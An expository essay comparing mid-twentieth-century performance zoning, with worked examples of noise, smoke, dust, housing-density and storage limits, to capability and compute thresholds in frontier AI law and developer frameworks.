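# Performance standards in zoning as a model for capability thresholds on frontier AI

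## What performance zoning and capability thresholds are

Performance zoning is a form of land-use law that allows any activity in a district as long as its measured effects, such as noise or smoke, stay within the district's limits. American planners developed it in the early 1950s as an alternative to ordinances that list the permitted activities by name. In AI regulation, a capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice build a weapon, at which a developer must take further safety or security measures. The two kinds of rule arose some seventy years apart in unrelated fields, and few writers have compared them, but both base legal consequences on measurements of what the regulated thing does or could do.

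### Zoning by list

Zoning laws control the use of land and buildings, and the size, shape and position of the buildings, according to Harrison, Ballard & Allen's *Plan for Rezoning the City of New York* (1950). Use-based zoning controls use by listing the activities each district allows. It is also called Euclidean zoning, after Euclid, Ohio, a Cleveland suburb whose zoning ordinance the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Company* (1926). The village had six classes of use district. The first allowed single-family houses, parks, farms and little else. Each later class added to the list, until the sixth allowed scrap yards, crematories and almost any kind of manufacturing. To apply the ordinance, an official mostly needed to know what an activity was called, although a few entries also set numerical limits. For example, a filling station in the fourth class could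 store no more than 1,000 gallons.

The justices accepted that such a list would exclude some industries that were neither offensive nor dangerous. They allowed the village this margin so that it could enforce the law effectively, and observed that the difference between harmful and harmless activities is sometimes so gradual that a legislature cannot easily separate them.

That margin became a problem after the Second World War, when manufacturers wanted sites for new plants and cities had already zoned most of their land, usually to industry's disadvantage. The American Planning Association's *Industrial Zoning Standards* (1955) reports that six national organizations formed a National Industrial Zoning Committee in 1950, and that the committee called for a new classification of industry based on modern manufacturing processes. Planners could agree that watchmaking was "light" industry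 and a blast furnace "heavy", but not on where to draw the line between the two. The labels also went out of date, because some industries that had counted as heavy ten years earlier had since cleaned up their operations.

In *Performance Standards in Industrial Zoning* (1951), the planner Dennis O'Harrow gave examples of how arbitrary the lists had become. Some cities classed a laundry with five employees as a business and one with six as an industry, and barred the larger one from the business district. Others capped the horsepower of individual machines, and the only reason he could find was that another city had done it first. The newest factories were single-storey, windowless and air-conditioned, with lawns and flower beds, and he thought many would be an asset to a residential district.

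### O'Harrow's three stages

O'Harrow took his remedy from building codes, which in his account had passed through three stages. His example was the party wall, which two adjoining buildings share. A primitive code required brick or stone. But some brick walls withstand a fire and others do not, so code writers moved to a specification code, which set the wall's thickness and method of construction. Builders then began using poured concrete and cinder block, which were faster and cheaper to use and, their promoters claimed, just as safe. The code writers realized that they cared only about whether the wall stopped a fire. A performance code therefore prescribes a test. The wall must keep its strength and block a laboratory fire that reaches 2,000° Fahrenheit in two hours, and a builder may use any material that passes.

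Zoning lagged behind, and only its side-yard rules had reached the specification stage. An ordinance might require two side yards, each at least five feet wide, without defining the light and air the neighbor should get. Industrial zoning was still primitive. O'Harrow guessed that 99 percent of ordinances had a clause allowing any other use that was "not objectionable" because of dust, odor, noise or vibration, without defining the term.

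His ideal standard replaces the description of an effect with a measurement. Inspectors measure the effect with standardized methods and instruments and compare the result with a limit the city has fixed in advance. If the effect is within the limit, the use is permissible in that zone. The ordinance no longer names industries or uses words like "substantial" and "offensive".

O'Harrow did not think the ideal was fully attainable. He reviewed eleven kinds of effect and found no measure for the last, which he called psychological. People in Detroit, for example, did not want a slaughterhouse next door, however clean it was. He thought cities might always have to prohibit certain industries by name in districts that mixed homes with industry. He expected specification standards to last for many years in several other fields.

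Cities soon adopted the idea. The American Planning Association names Niagara Falls, New York, as one of the earliest, with a 1951 ordinance that opened one industrial district to any manufacturer whose smoke, dust and odor stayed inside the district and whose noise at the boundary was no louder than average street traffic. Warren Township in Michigan and Parsippany-Troy Hills in New Jersey were the first to try to replace lists entirely with measurements. Chicago set aside $12,000 in 1954 for research into suitable limits, and its 1957 ordinance became nationally known for them, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago. Kendig (2018), in *The Effect of Zoning Systems on Plan Implementation*, credits Chicago with the first use of the concept, but the 1955 account puts other places ahead of it. In 1973 Bucks County, Pennsylvania, where Kendig was chief of local planning, published a model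 code that extended performance standards from factories to all development, including limits on how densely an owner could build.

### Performance standards and design standards

Scholars of regulation also draw O'Harrow's distinction outside zoning. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) defines a performance standard as a rule that specifies the outcome and leaves the means to the regulated party. A design standard specifies the means, as O'Harrow's specification code did. Performance standards let firms look for the cheapest way to comply, and they can remain usable when technology changes. But the government has to be able to specify, measure and monitor performance, and in some fields reliable information about performance is difficult or impossible to get. Some firms, especially small ones, would also rather be told how to comply than pay to work it out themselves.

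The line between performance standards and specifications is less firm than the definitions suggest. Coglianese and Nash treat a rule that keeps vegetation at least three feet from a railroad track as a tightly specified performance standard, while O'Harrow treated a five-foot side yard as a specification. The rules have much the same form but different goals. If the goal is a clear track, three feet of clearance is close to the outcome itself, whereas a five-foot yard is only one way to give a neighbor light and air. A rule can therefore set a number that can be measured reliably and still address the harm that prompted it only indirectly.

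### The vocabulary of AI thresholds

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system at or near the most capable level of its time. Such systems run on foundation models, which developers train at great expense on large amounts of data and which can power many applications. Definitions differ on what counts as "near". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes a model if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Both definitions compare a system with others, so it can drop out of the category because its rivals improved, whereas a factory's noise level doesn't depend on how loud its neighbors are.

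A model evaluation is a test that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might give the model some software and count the security flaws it finds. The result depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and additional training that evaluators use to bring out the model's full ability. If elicitation is weak, the test will understate that ability. Performance can also be hard to measure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that most human activities have no generally agreed performance metrics, but gives the analysis of medical scans as a task where regulators could measure people and machines objectively and set a minimum standard from the results.

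A capability threshold turns the result of such tests into an obligation. Anthropic defines it as a level of ability, specified in advance, that signals a meaningful increase in risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that definition and several of the company's thresholds, including the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. O'Harrow would have rejected "significantly" as too vague. The same assessment found that Anthropic had defined only one of its thresholds quantitatively and had not indicated how it would measure that one. Judged by the standard of 1951, capability thresholds are performance standards in intention, but many still use the language of the primitive stage.

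A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply. Legislators use it as a proxy for harm that they cannot measure directly or in time. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a developer can estimate this figure before training begins, but can evaluate the model only once it exists. They also find that compute predicts risk poorly, and would use it at most as an easy first filter. The closest equivalent in zoning is the horsepower cap that O'Harrow complained about, since both measure what goes into a machine and regulators must infer its effects. The compute threshold is easier to justify,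 because regulators need some way of choosing which models to examine.

### Where the two kinds of rule meet and part

Performance zoning and capability thresholds both regulate what a thing does or can do instead of what it is called. This parallel is an inference from the two sets of rules. Writers on AI have tended to cite other precedents, such as crash tests for cars and permits for air pollution.

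Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a long-running debate over whether the law should regulate AI models or the uses people make of them. (They favor regulating the large developers as companies instead.) A use-based AI law resembles the Euclid list because it attaches duties to named activities, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. People keep finding uses for general-purpose models that such a list does not cover, just as industry in the 1940s kept developing processes that the zoning lists did not cover. Advocates of use-based AI rules defend them as leaving developers free to experiment, whereas zoning planners considered the list rigid and were trying to get away from it.

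Most AI standards have not made O'Harrow's shift to measuring performance. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes current standards as almost exclusively process-based, meaning that they govern how a developer builds and manages a system. It proposes standards for what a system must demonstrably be able to do before anyone deploys it.

Capability thresholds differ greatly from most zoning limits, which are emission standards. An emission standard caps an effect that is already occurring, and an inspector can measure it at the lot line. With a capability threshold, the evaluator tries to establish what someone could do with the model, preferably before anyone has done it. Zoning does have a smaller group of rules, called hazard standards, that limit something that could cause harm but has not, such as Euclid's limit of 1,000 gallons of gasoline. O'Harrow saw that fire risk was a "potential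 danger" and needed separate treatment. He proposed borrowing the schedules of fire insurers, who added nothing to the rate for an ordinary office and as much as 245 percent for a plant bottling acetylene. Those schedules were based on extensive practical experience with fires. Nobody has comparable experience of catastrophes caused by AI, so capability thresholds have less evidence behind them than even their nearest precedent in zoning had.

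The consequences of crossing the line also differ. A factory that exceeds a zone's limits may not operate there, whereas a model that crosses a capability threshold usually remains lawful and its developer takes on further duties. Bommasani and colleagues similarly define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. Coglianese and Nash list the use of performance to trigger a stricter tier of regulation separately from performance standards proper. There are proposed exceptions, such as the compute threshold in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which would trigger a pause.

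Zoning could exclude an industry from a district entirely because the city had other districts, and O'Harrow insisted that cities set aside an area for industries that unavoidably produce odors. A released model can't be confined to one area in this way. The nearest equivalent would be limits on who may use it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers of access and observes that present thresholds have little to do with who obtains a capability downstream.

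Another difference is that planners could rely on physics to make predictions from their measurements, while no such theory connects an AI model's benchmark score with its behavior in daily use. Sound weakens with distance in a known way, so they could use a noise reading at one point to predict the level at another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same observation about crash tests: a car that withstands a collision at 100 kilometers per hour should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers understand the causes involved.

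### The five questions of 1955

By 1955 most planners endorsed the theory of performance standards, and practical experience of administering them was, in the American Planning Association's words, "practically nil". The doubts concerned administration, and came down to five questions:

1. What limits are reasonable?
2. How can officials tell, before anyone builds a plant, whether it will comply once it is running?
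3. Can an ordinary building inspector learn to make the measurements?
4. What should a city do about a plant that complied at first and later violates the limits?
5. What should it do about existing uses that do not meet the new standards?

All five questions apply to AI with little change. The unbuilt plant corresponds to a model still in training, and the existing uses correspond to models that people have already downloaded. The rest of the comparison follows these questions, beginning with how planners turned a complaint about noise or smoke into a number.

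## How a zoning performance standard is written and calculated

The drafter of a performance standard has to name the effect it limits, choose a unit and an instrument, fix the point where inspectors take the reading, and set a limit for each district. People mind some noises more than a meter reading suggests, so the drafter may add corrections for them. Furnaces don't burn evenly all day, so the drafter also has to decide whether a plant may exceed the limit for a few minutes. If one of these parts is missing, two careful inspectors can disagree about whether the same factory complies. A capability threshold for AI needs equivalents of most of these parts, and zoning offers examples from a field where drafters already had meters and charts.

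In *Industrial Zoning Standards* (1955), the American Society of Planning Officials compared 11 ordinances, seven adopted by local governments since 1952 and four still proposed. They varied widely in completeness. Ten set numerical limits for smoke and ten for noise, because engineers had developed ways to measure both. Only Center Line, Michigan, set numerical limits for toxic gases. Seven ordinances had rules on glare and heat, all without numbers. A typical rule required a factory to do its welding where nobody outside the property could see it. The Society considered this adequate, although units for light and heat existed.

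There was no instrument for measuring odor, and most drafters just banned objectionable smells. Chicago's proposal came closest to a measurement. In its lightest manufacturing district, odors could not be readily detectable at the lot line. In the middle district, the same test applied after one part of the odorous air was mixed with four parts of clean air. The test still relied on a person's sense of smell, but the dilution gave the city two levels of strictness.

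### Noise limits by octave band

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. The decibel scale compares the size of that variation with a fixed reference pressure of 20 micropascals, roughly the faintest sound a young person with undamaged hearing can detect. If *p* is the measured pressure and *p₀* the reference, the level in decibels is 20 × log₁₀(*p*/*p₀*), so every tenfold increase in pressure adds 20 decibels. According to OSHA's *Noise* (2013), a manual for U.S. workplace safety inspectors, sound becomes painful at about ten million times the reference pressure, which the formula converts to 140 decibels.

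Factory noise mixes many frequencies, and people find high frequencies much more disturbing than low ones at the same sound pressure. An inspector can therefore fit the meter with filters that divide the sound into octave bands. In each band the highest frequency is twice the lowest, so one band runs from 75 to 150 cycles per second and the next from 150 to 300. The inspector takes a reading in each band and compares it with that band's limit.

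Only Chicago and Clarkstown, New York, had limits of this kind. Chicago got its figures from the Armour Research Foundation and Clarkstown from the acoustical consultants Bolt, Beranek and Newman. The proposed maximums, in decibels, were:

| Octave band (cycles per second) | Chicago, residence boundary | Chicago, business boundary | Clarkstown, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 75 | 72 | 79 | 69 |
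| 75–150 | 67 | 74 | 54 |
| 150–300 | 59 | 66 | 47 |
| 300–600 | 52 | 59 | 41 |
| 600–1,200 | 46 | 53 | 37 |
| 1,200–2,400 | 40 | 47 | 34 |
| 2,400–4,800 | 34 | 41 | 31 |
| Above 4,800 | 32 | 39 | 28 |

At a residence boundary, Chicago's limit falls from 72 decibels in the lowest frequency band to 32 in the highest. This 40-decibel difference allows sound in the lowest band to have a hundred times the pressure of sound in the highest. A plant must comply in every band, so a 45-decibel whistle at 3,000 cycles per second would violate the standard, although a 60-decibel hum at 100 cycles per second would not.

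The Society considered these two sets of limits the most scientifically prepared to date, yet they differ by up to 13 decibels in a single band, more than a fourfold difference in sound pressure. Part of the gap arises because Clarkstown allowed 5 decibels more during the day, while Chicago had one limit for all hours. The rest comes from how much noise each place was willing to accept. A city still had to choose how strict to be, even if an expert could tell it how to express the limit.

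Most of the other ordinances set a single decibel limit. Center Line allowed 85 decibels by day in its heaviest industrial district. The Society thought 85 decibels was probably bearable at frequencies below 150 cycles per second and practically insufferable above 4,000. It also warned that if a court read it strictly, a single decibel limit without octave bands, an instrument standard or frequency weighting was meaningless.

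Frequency weighting is the simpler remedy. A weighted meter automatically discounts some frequencies and displays one number. The Society expected this to be the easiest method for a town to understand and administer, although it reported that acoustical scientists were skeptical. The A-weighted scale, which heavily discounts very low frequencies, has since become common in noise ordinances. Nelson (2025), in *Time-Varying and Continuous Ordinance Limits*, a briefing for Prince William County, Virginia, objected that A-weighting under-represents low frequencies and recommended octave bands because they better match a noise's impact. The City of Portland's code normally applies A-weighted limits but requires octave-band readings when the noise control officer finds that the A-weighted limits would not protect the public.

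Three of the 1955 ordinances used another unit, the sone, which measures loudness as people hear it. A sound of 2 sones seems twice as loud as a sound of 1 sone. O'Harrow reported that surveyors had found between 5 and 65 sones in Chicago's industrial districts, and that an acoustics researcher had suggested a limit of 40. No instrument could read sones directly, so an inspector had to calculate them from other readings. The Society therefore preferred decibels, even though it thought sones measured annoyance reasonably well.

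### Where the inspector stands, and what the inspector adds

A noise limit must specify where the noise is measured, because sound weakens with distance. In open air, the level from a small source drops by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. For example, a machine that produces 90 decibels at one meter produces 84 at two meters and 78 at four. A factory that exceeds the limit by 6 decibels at its property line can comply by moving the machine twice as far from the line, without making it quieter. O'Harrow approved of this because zoning officials already used setbacks. He rejected the researcher's proposal to measure 25 feet from the property line. He argued that the line itself was a better place to measure because zoning was meant to control annoyance on the adjoining property.

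In Clarkstown, the measuring point depended on the effect. Inspectors would check smoke, dust, liquid waste and fire hazards at the source, and vibration at the lot line. For noise, odor and glare, the point also depended on the district. A business in a residential district had to meet the limit 25 feet from its main building, or at the lot line if that was closer. A factory in a manufacturing district had to meet it only at the boundary of the nearest residential district. To investigate a complaint about noise, odor or glare, officials had to take observations on at least three non-consecutive days from at least three points spread around the site.

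The proposed ordinance for Rye, New York, varied the noise limit according to what lay across the lot line. A laboratory could produce 50 decibels at a lot line shared with a residential district, 60 if a street no more than 50 feet wide separated them, and 70 if the street was wider. Chicago had no noise limit inside its manufacturing districts. The Society saw a risk in that, since a factory also deserves some protection from the factory next door. Chicago's limits also excluded motor vehicles and other transportation, so they covered only part of the noise a plant brought to the neighborhood.

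Clarkstown then adjusted the limits for the character of the noise. It subtracted 5 decibels from the limit in every band for hammering and other impulsive sounds, and another 5 for periodic sounds such as a hum or screech. It added 5 decibels for a business that operated only by day. It also added 5, 10 or 15 decibels if the source ran for less than 20, 5 or 1 percent of any hour. For example, a workshop might use a drop hammer by day for two minutes an hour. In the band from 600 to 1,200 cycles per second, the basic limit is 37 decibels. Adding 5 for daytime operation and 10 for the short running time, then subtracting 5 for hammering, gives a limit of 47 decibels.

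These corrections replaced a judgment about annoying noises with a calculation. Chicago's drafters instead required that objectionable intermittent sounds not "become a nuisance to adjacent uses", the kind of language O'Harrow had hoped to remove. Their proposal also admitted manufacturers to the lighter districts only if they met the numerical standards and were not "injurious or offensive" to the neighbors.

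### Reading smoke against a chart

Smoke was the easiest effect to regulate because cities had decades of experience with it and could measure it with a paper chart. Maximilian Ringelmann, a professor of agricultural engineering in Paris, devised the chart in the late nineteenth century, and Boston's smoke ordinance recognized it by 1910. The U.S. Bureau of Mines' *Ringelmann Smoke Chart* (1967) explains how to draw and use it. Each card is a grid of black lines on white. On card 1, the lines are 1 millimeter thick and leave white squares 9 millimeters wide, so black covers 19 percent of the surface. On each later card, the lines are thicker and black covers about 20 percentage points more, until card 5 is solid black.

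The observer sets up the chart at eye level, in line with the chimney and far enough away for the grids to blur into shades of gray. The observer looks from the smoke to the chart and writes down the number of the closest shade. To find the average density, the observer repeats this every 15 or 30 seconds, adds up the numbers, multiplies the sum by 20 percent and divides by the number of readings. The Bureau's sample sheet has 240 readings over one hour that add up to 264, so the average density is 264 × 20 ÷ 240, or 22 percent.

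An average of 22 percent is only slightly darker than No. 1 smoke, but on the same sheet the smoke was darker than No. 1 for almost 19 minutes and No. 3 or worse for about ten. Whether this chimney complies depends on the wording of the limit. It would easily fail the rule in Southfield Township, Michigan, which allowed nothing darker than No. 1 except No. 2 smoke for up to four minutes in any half hour.

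All ten ordinances with smoke limits allowed short periods of darker smoke because operators have to clean their fires and blow soot out of the boilers. A limit without exceptions would have made this ordinary maintenance illegal. In its lightest manufacturing district, Chicago doubled each chimney's hourly smoke allowance for one hour a day to allow for this work. The basic limits ranged from smokeless fuel only in one Parsippany-Troy Hills district to No. 3 in one Bismarck district.

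The Bureau had not designed the chart for regulation and warned of its limits. How dark smoke looks depends partly on the sunlight, the color of the particles and the depth of the column. The Bureau thought trained observers still got good practical results, but doubted that they should report fractions of a chart number.

### Pounds of dust per acre

Most smoke-abatement rules limited the concentration of dust, usually to 0.3 grains per cubic foot of flue gas (a grain is about 65 milligrams). An operator could meet a concentration limit alone by blowing extra air up the chimney, which dilutes the dust without removing any. Drafters therefore specified the measurement conditions, commonly a gas temperature of 500° Fahrenheit and no more than 50 percent excess air.

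Chicago's consultants limited the weight of the dust instead. Their proposal allowed 1 pound per hour for each acre of the lot in the lightest manufacturing district, 3 pounds in the middle district and 8 pounds in the heaviest. A plant on 10 acres could emit 10, 30 or 80 pounds an hour, depending on its district. The city estimated that an average industrial acre emitted 50 pounds a day, or about 2 pounds an hour, so an average plant would have been well over the limit in the lightest district and within it in the other two.

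To calculate these net figures, the inspector first divides the hourly emission from each source by the lot's acreage, then deducts allowances for the height of the chimney and the speed and temperature of the gas, because high, fast and hot smoke travels farther and thins out before it reaches the ground. Finally, the inspector adds up the net figures for all the sources on the lot.

Suppose a plant in the middle district has 10 acres and one chimney, which emits 40 pounds an hour. The gross rate is 4 pounds per acre. The plant gets allowances of 0.20 for the chimney's height of 150 feet, 0.60 for the gas's exit speed of 20 feet per second, and 0.12 for its temperature of 500°. The net rate is 4 − 0.92 = 3.08 pounds per acre, slightly over the limit of 3.

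The owner can now comply in several ways without collecting any dust. Raising the chimney to 200 feet increases the height allowance to 0.30 and lowers the net rate to 2.98. Expanding the site to 20 acres lowers the gross rate to 2 pounds per acre. It also raises the plant's permitted total, before any allowances, from 30 pounds an hour to 60, so the plant could increase its emissions by half and still comply. The owner could also add a second chimney, because the inspector deducts the allowances from each source separately. If two identical 150-foot chimneys each emit half the dust, each has a gross rate of 2 and a net rate of 1.08, and the plant's total falls to 2.16. A taller chimney spreads the dust more thinly, but buying land doesn't affect the air unless the extra acres would otherwise have held another source of dust.

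That last condition was the reason for a per-acre limit. If every acre in a district has an allowance of 3 pounds, a plant that buys a neighboring acre takes over that acre's allowance, and the district's maximum total emissions stay the same. O'Harrow had proposed the same kind of limit for industrial sewage, where the city had a fixed amount of sewer capacity to divide. He measured a factory's waste by the number of residents who would produce as much. A slaughterhouse killing 1,000 hogs a day produced as much waste as 2,430 people. The slaughterhouse would need about 2.4 acres where the city allowed the equivalent of 1,000 people per acre, and almost 49 acres where it allowed 50. If the owner found a process that produced half the waste, the plant would need half the land. O'Harrow considered it an advantage of the method that owners could choose between using more land and producing less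 waste.

To set dust limits they could defend, Chicago's planners relied on what industry could achieve at a reasonable cost. The figures per acre came from an analysis of what various industries and furnaces actually emitted. A separate rule said that particles larger than 44 microns could make up no more than a tenth of the dust by weight. Jack Smith, the city's planner, justified this rule on the grounds that equipment to catch particles of that size had become relatively inexpensive. This reasoning does not show how well the limits matched the soiling and damage that residents suffered.

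### Homes per acre

The performance zoning that Kendig and his colleagues developed in Bucks County two decades later also works by the acre, but it starts from the land's natural features. *Performance zoning* (Bucks County Planning Commission, 1973) set out the system. The planning commission in neighboring Chester County describes the basic method. The owner maps the wetlands, floodplains, steep slopes, woods and other features that the municipality wants to protect, subtracts their area from the site, and may then build on the remainder at the density the ordinance permits. Bucks County used its regulations almost exclusively for housing.

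Planners call the arithmetic a site-capacity calculation. Take a tract of 50 acres of which 10 are protected, in a district that allows two homes per acre of buildable land:

- Buildable land: 50 − 10 = 40 acres.
- Homes: 40 × 2 = 80.
- Hard surface, at an impervious-surface ratio of 0.20: 40 × 0.20 = 8 acres.

Impervious surfaces are those that rain cannot soak through, such as roofs, streets, driveways and patios. In this example, the owner can cover up to 8 acres with them, or a tenth of an acre per home, including its share of the streets.

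The difficult step is finding the 10 protected acres. Bedminster Township's *Environmental Protection Ordinances (Performance Zoning)*, from Bucks County, assigns each type of land a protection ratio. Floodplains and wetlands have a ratio of 1.00, so the owner must leave all of them alone. Slopes of 25 percent or more have a ratio of 0.85, and ordinary woodland has 0.50. If two features overlap, the owner applies only the higher ratio. A tract with 4 acres of floodplain and 12 separate acres of ordinary woodland has (4 × 1.00) + (12 × 0.50) = 10 protected acres.

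Bedminster's full calculation subtracts more land before and after this step. The owner first subtracts existing road and utility corridors, and any land that a road or major stream cuts off from the rest. In the township's R-3 district, the owner must then set aside a fifth of the land that has no protected features, so that residents have dry, level land for recreation. In the 50-acre example, that is a fifth of 34 acres, or 6.8 acres, which reduces the buildable land to 33.2 acres and the number of homes from 80 to 66.

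The district also requires a minimum share of open space. The owner compares this minimum with the land already set aside and deducts whichever is greater. In a plan submitted to Buckingham Township (2021) for a tract of 74.936 acres, the required open space was half the tract, or 37.468 acres, and the protected resources covered 37.659 acres. The planners subtracted the larger figure, which left 37.277 acres to build on, and proposed 41 homes.

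Some municipalities also cap the result. *Site Capacity Calculations*, a worked example in the zoning code of Valparaiso, Indiana, uses a 97.20-acre site with 80.46 buildable acres. At 1.965 homes per buildable acre, the site could hold 158 homes. But a separate calculation for the district gives 152, and the developer may build no more than the smaller number.

Two townships could publish the same density and impervious-surface ratio and still allow quite different developments, because the wording of each ordinance determines which site area those figures apply to. Bedminster applies the ratio to the site area before deducting the protected land, so a ratio of 0.20 would permit 10 acres of hard surface on the 50-acre tract instead of 8. Some other ordinances also multiply the permitted density by that larger area, which would give 100 homes instead of 80.

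As in Chicago, an owner who buys more land may build more. Chicago's dust rule counted every acre of the lot, but the simple form of this calculation counts only buildable land, so ten acres of wetland would not increase the number of homes allowed.

The 1955 review would not have called any of these limits performance standards. It classed controls on density, yards and building height as specification standards, and explained that cities used them to influence traffic and appearance because they had no suitable way to measure either. It suggested that a true performance standard for traffic might set a maximum of 100 vehicle trips per acre per day. Much of the appeal of Bucks County's housing limits is that they are easy to calculate from a map and a site plan. The developer can work them out before construction begins, and nobody has to measure the stream afterward to apply the formula.

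### Storage limits for flammable liquids

A hazard standard can use the same parts, although there is no emission to measure. Standards for flammable liquids usually use the volume stored and the flash point, the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapor to catch fire. A laboratory finds the flash point by heating a sample in a closed cup and testing the vapor with a flame.

The drafter then allows less storage for liquids that ignite more easily. For example, a municipal code may cap aboveground storage at 400,000 gallons for liquids with a flash point over 187° Fahrenheit, 200,000 gallons for those between 105° and 187°, and 100,000 gallons for those below 105°. Gasoline falls in the strictest class. The limits apply to tank capacity, so a half-empty tank counts at its full capacity. An inspector can check compliance from the plans and the liquid's label before the first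 delivery.

Chicago's 1955 proposal classified materials by how fast they burn, and combined the classes with distances and building requirements. Its two lighter manufacturing districts excluded materials that produce flammable vapors at ordinary temperatures. The heaviest district allowed them, but not within 600 feet of another district. In the lightest district, a plant could keep fast-burning materials inside fireproof walls if the building stood 40 feet from the lot line or had automatic sprinklers. This was a mixed rule because it classified materials by how dangerous they were but also specified precautions, such as walls and sprinklers.

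### How drafting errors defeat a standard

Precise units can make a badly written rule worse, because they leave a court less room to infer what the drafter meant. The American Society of Planning Officials found one ordinance that required noise to stay within the limit 90 percent of the time and never to exceed it "by more than ten (10) per cent". The ordinance also specified a meter with a "frequency-weighing" network, though the correct term is "weighting", and cited instrument standards from the U.S. Bureau of Standards, which did not issue any.

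The ten percent was the serious mistake, because decibels are logarithmic and a percentage of a decibel figure has no fixed physical meaning. If the limit is 60 decibels, the natural reading is that a plant may occasionally reach 66. The Acoustic Glossary and the University of Maryland's *Amplitude measurement* both confirm that six decibels is a factor of two in sound pressure, so the plant could double its sound pressure. The tolerance would also grow with the limit. A district with a limit of 80 decibels would allow 88, which is two and a half times the pressure.

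The other reading is that the sound pressure itself may rise by 10 percent. The level then increases by 20 × log₁₀(1.1), or about 0.8 decibels, to 60.8. Few inspectors could enforce such a small margin. For comparison, under the City of San Mateo's *Noise* section, a noise counts as measurable if the meter's needle varies by no more than two decibels in either direction.

The Society and O'Harrow warned planners about technical mistakes but also made some themselves. In explaining the problem, the Society wrote that 6 decibels was an increase of about 400 percent in sound pressure, when the increase is 100 percent. It also wrote, incorrectly, that 10 percent more pressure would give about 60.3 decibels. The first error probably comes from confusing pressure with power. Power rises with the square of pressure, so 6 decibels means four times the power, which is an increase of 300 percent. O'Harrow's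 notes of 1951 similarly give 3 decibels for a doubling of pressure, when that is the figure for a doubling of power.

Albuquerque's ordinance had two errors that were easier to spot. It limited dust to 0.3 grams per cubic foot, where the standard figure was 0.3 grains. A gram is about 15.4 grains, so the ordinance allowed about 15 times as much dust as other cities normally accepted. It also limited smoke to "10% blackness" on the Ringelmann chart in one district and allowed brief periods of 30 percent in others. The chart's shades go up in steps of 20 percent, so an inspector could not read either value from it.

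Borrowed tables could also leave a limit unclear. For odors, Clarkstown referred to a chemical industry manual that listed the lowest concentrations people could smell. For hydrogen sulfide, the manual cited four authorities, whose figures ranged from 0.025 to 1.0 parts per million. Unless the ordinance named the figure to use, a plant could meet one authority's figure while exceeding another's by a factor of 40.

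The Society blamed planners for adopting measurements in technical fields they knew little about, and feared that one faulty standard could discredit a whole ordinance. But a city could also weaken a rule by trying too hard to make it objective. Clarkstown's draft prohibited vibration that was "discernible" to people for three minutes or more in any hour of the day. Before adoption, officials expected to delete that sentence because the word left too much to an inspector's discretion. The rest of the provision relied on a government bulletin about quarry blasting, and would probably have restricted only that.

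## How a capability-threshold rule is written

The frontier AI laws in force or about to take effect at the end of 2026 give exact figures for training computation and company revenue, but not for how capable a model may be. They leave that limit to the developers, who mostly define it in words rather than numbers. The full rule is therefore split between the statute, which determines which companies are covered, and each company's own framework, which contains the threshold and the safeguards.

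### Counting operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running text through it in small pieces called tokens. Engineers usually estimate the computation as six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that American lawmakers have used.

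The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the order had two definitions. One described dangerous models in words, for example those that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons. The other, meant to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote technical conditions, required reporting for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. The lower figure works like a stricter zoning district, since the drafters presumably expected more harm from the same amount of computation in biology.

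The order's placeholder covered a general-purpose model only if it exceeded 10²⁶. The EU's AI Act instead covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that exceeds 10²⁵ is presumed to have them. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure, based on seven criteria listed in an annex, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users.

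A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the figure, or of learning that it will. It can contest the presumption by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also amend the figure as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new statute.

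In May 2024 California's Senate passed a version of a bill, SB 1047, that combined computation with capability. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and also any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. The second test would have extended the bill to efficient models that needed less computation. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which narrowed the bill, and the governor vetoed the result. The discarded test came closer to a statutory limit on capability than anything in the state laws that followed, although it did not name a benchmark.

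California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also has annual gross revenue above $500 million. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but only large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

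New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies its framework duty above the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes its duties for large frontier developers.

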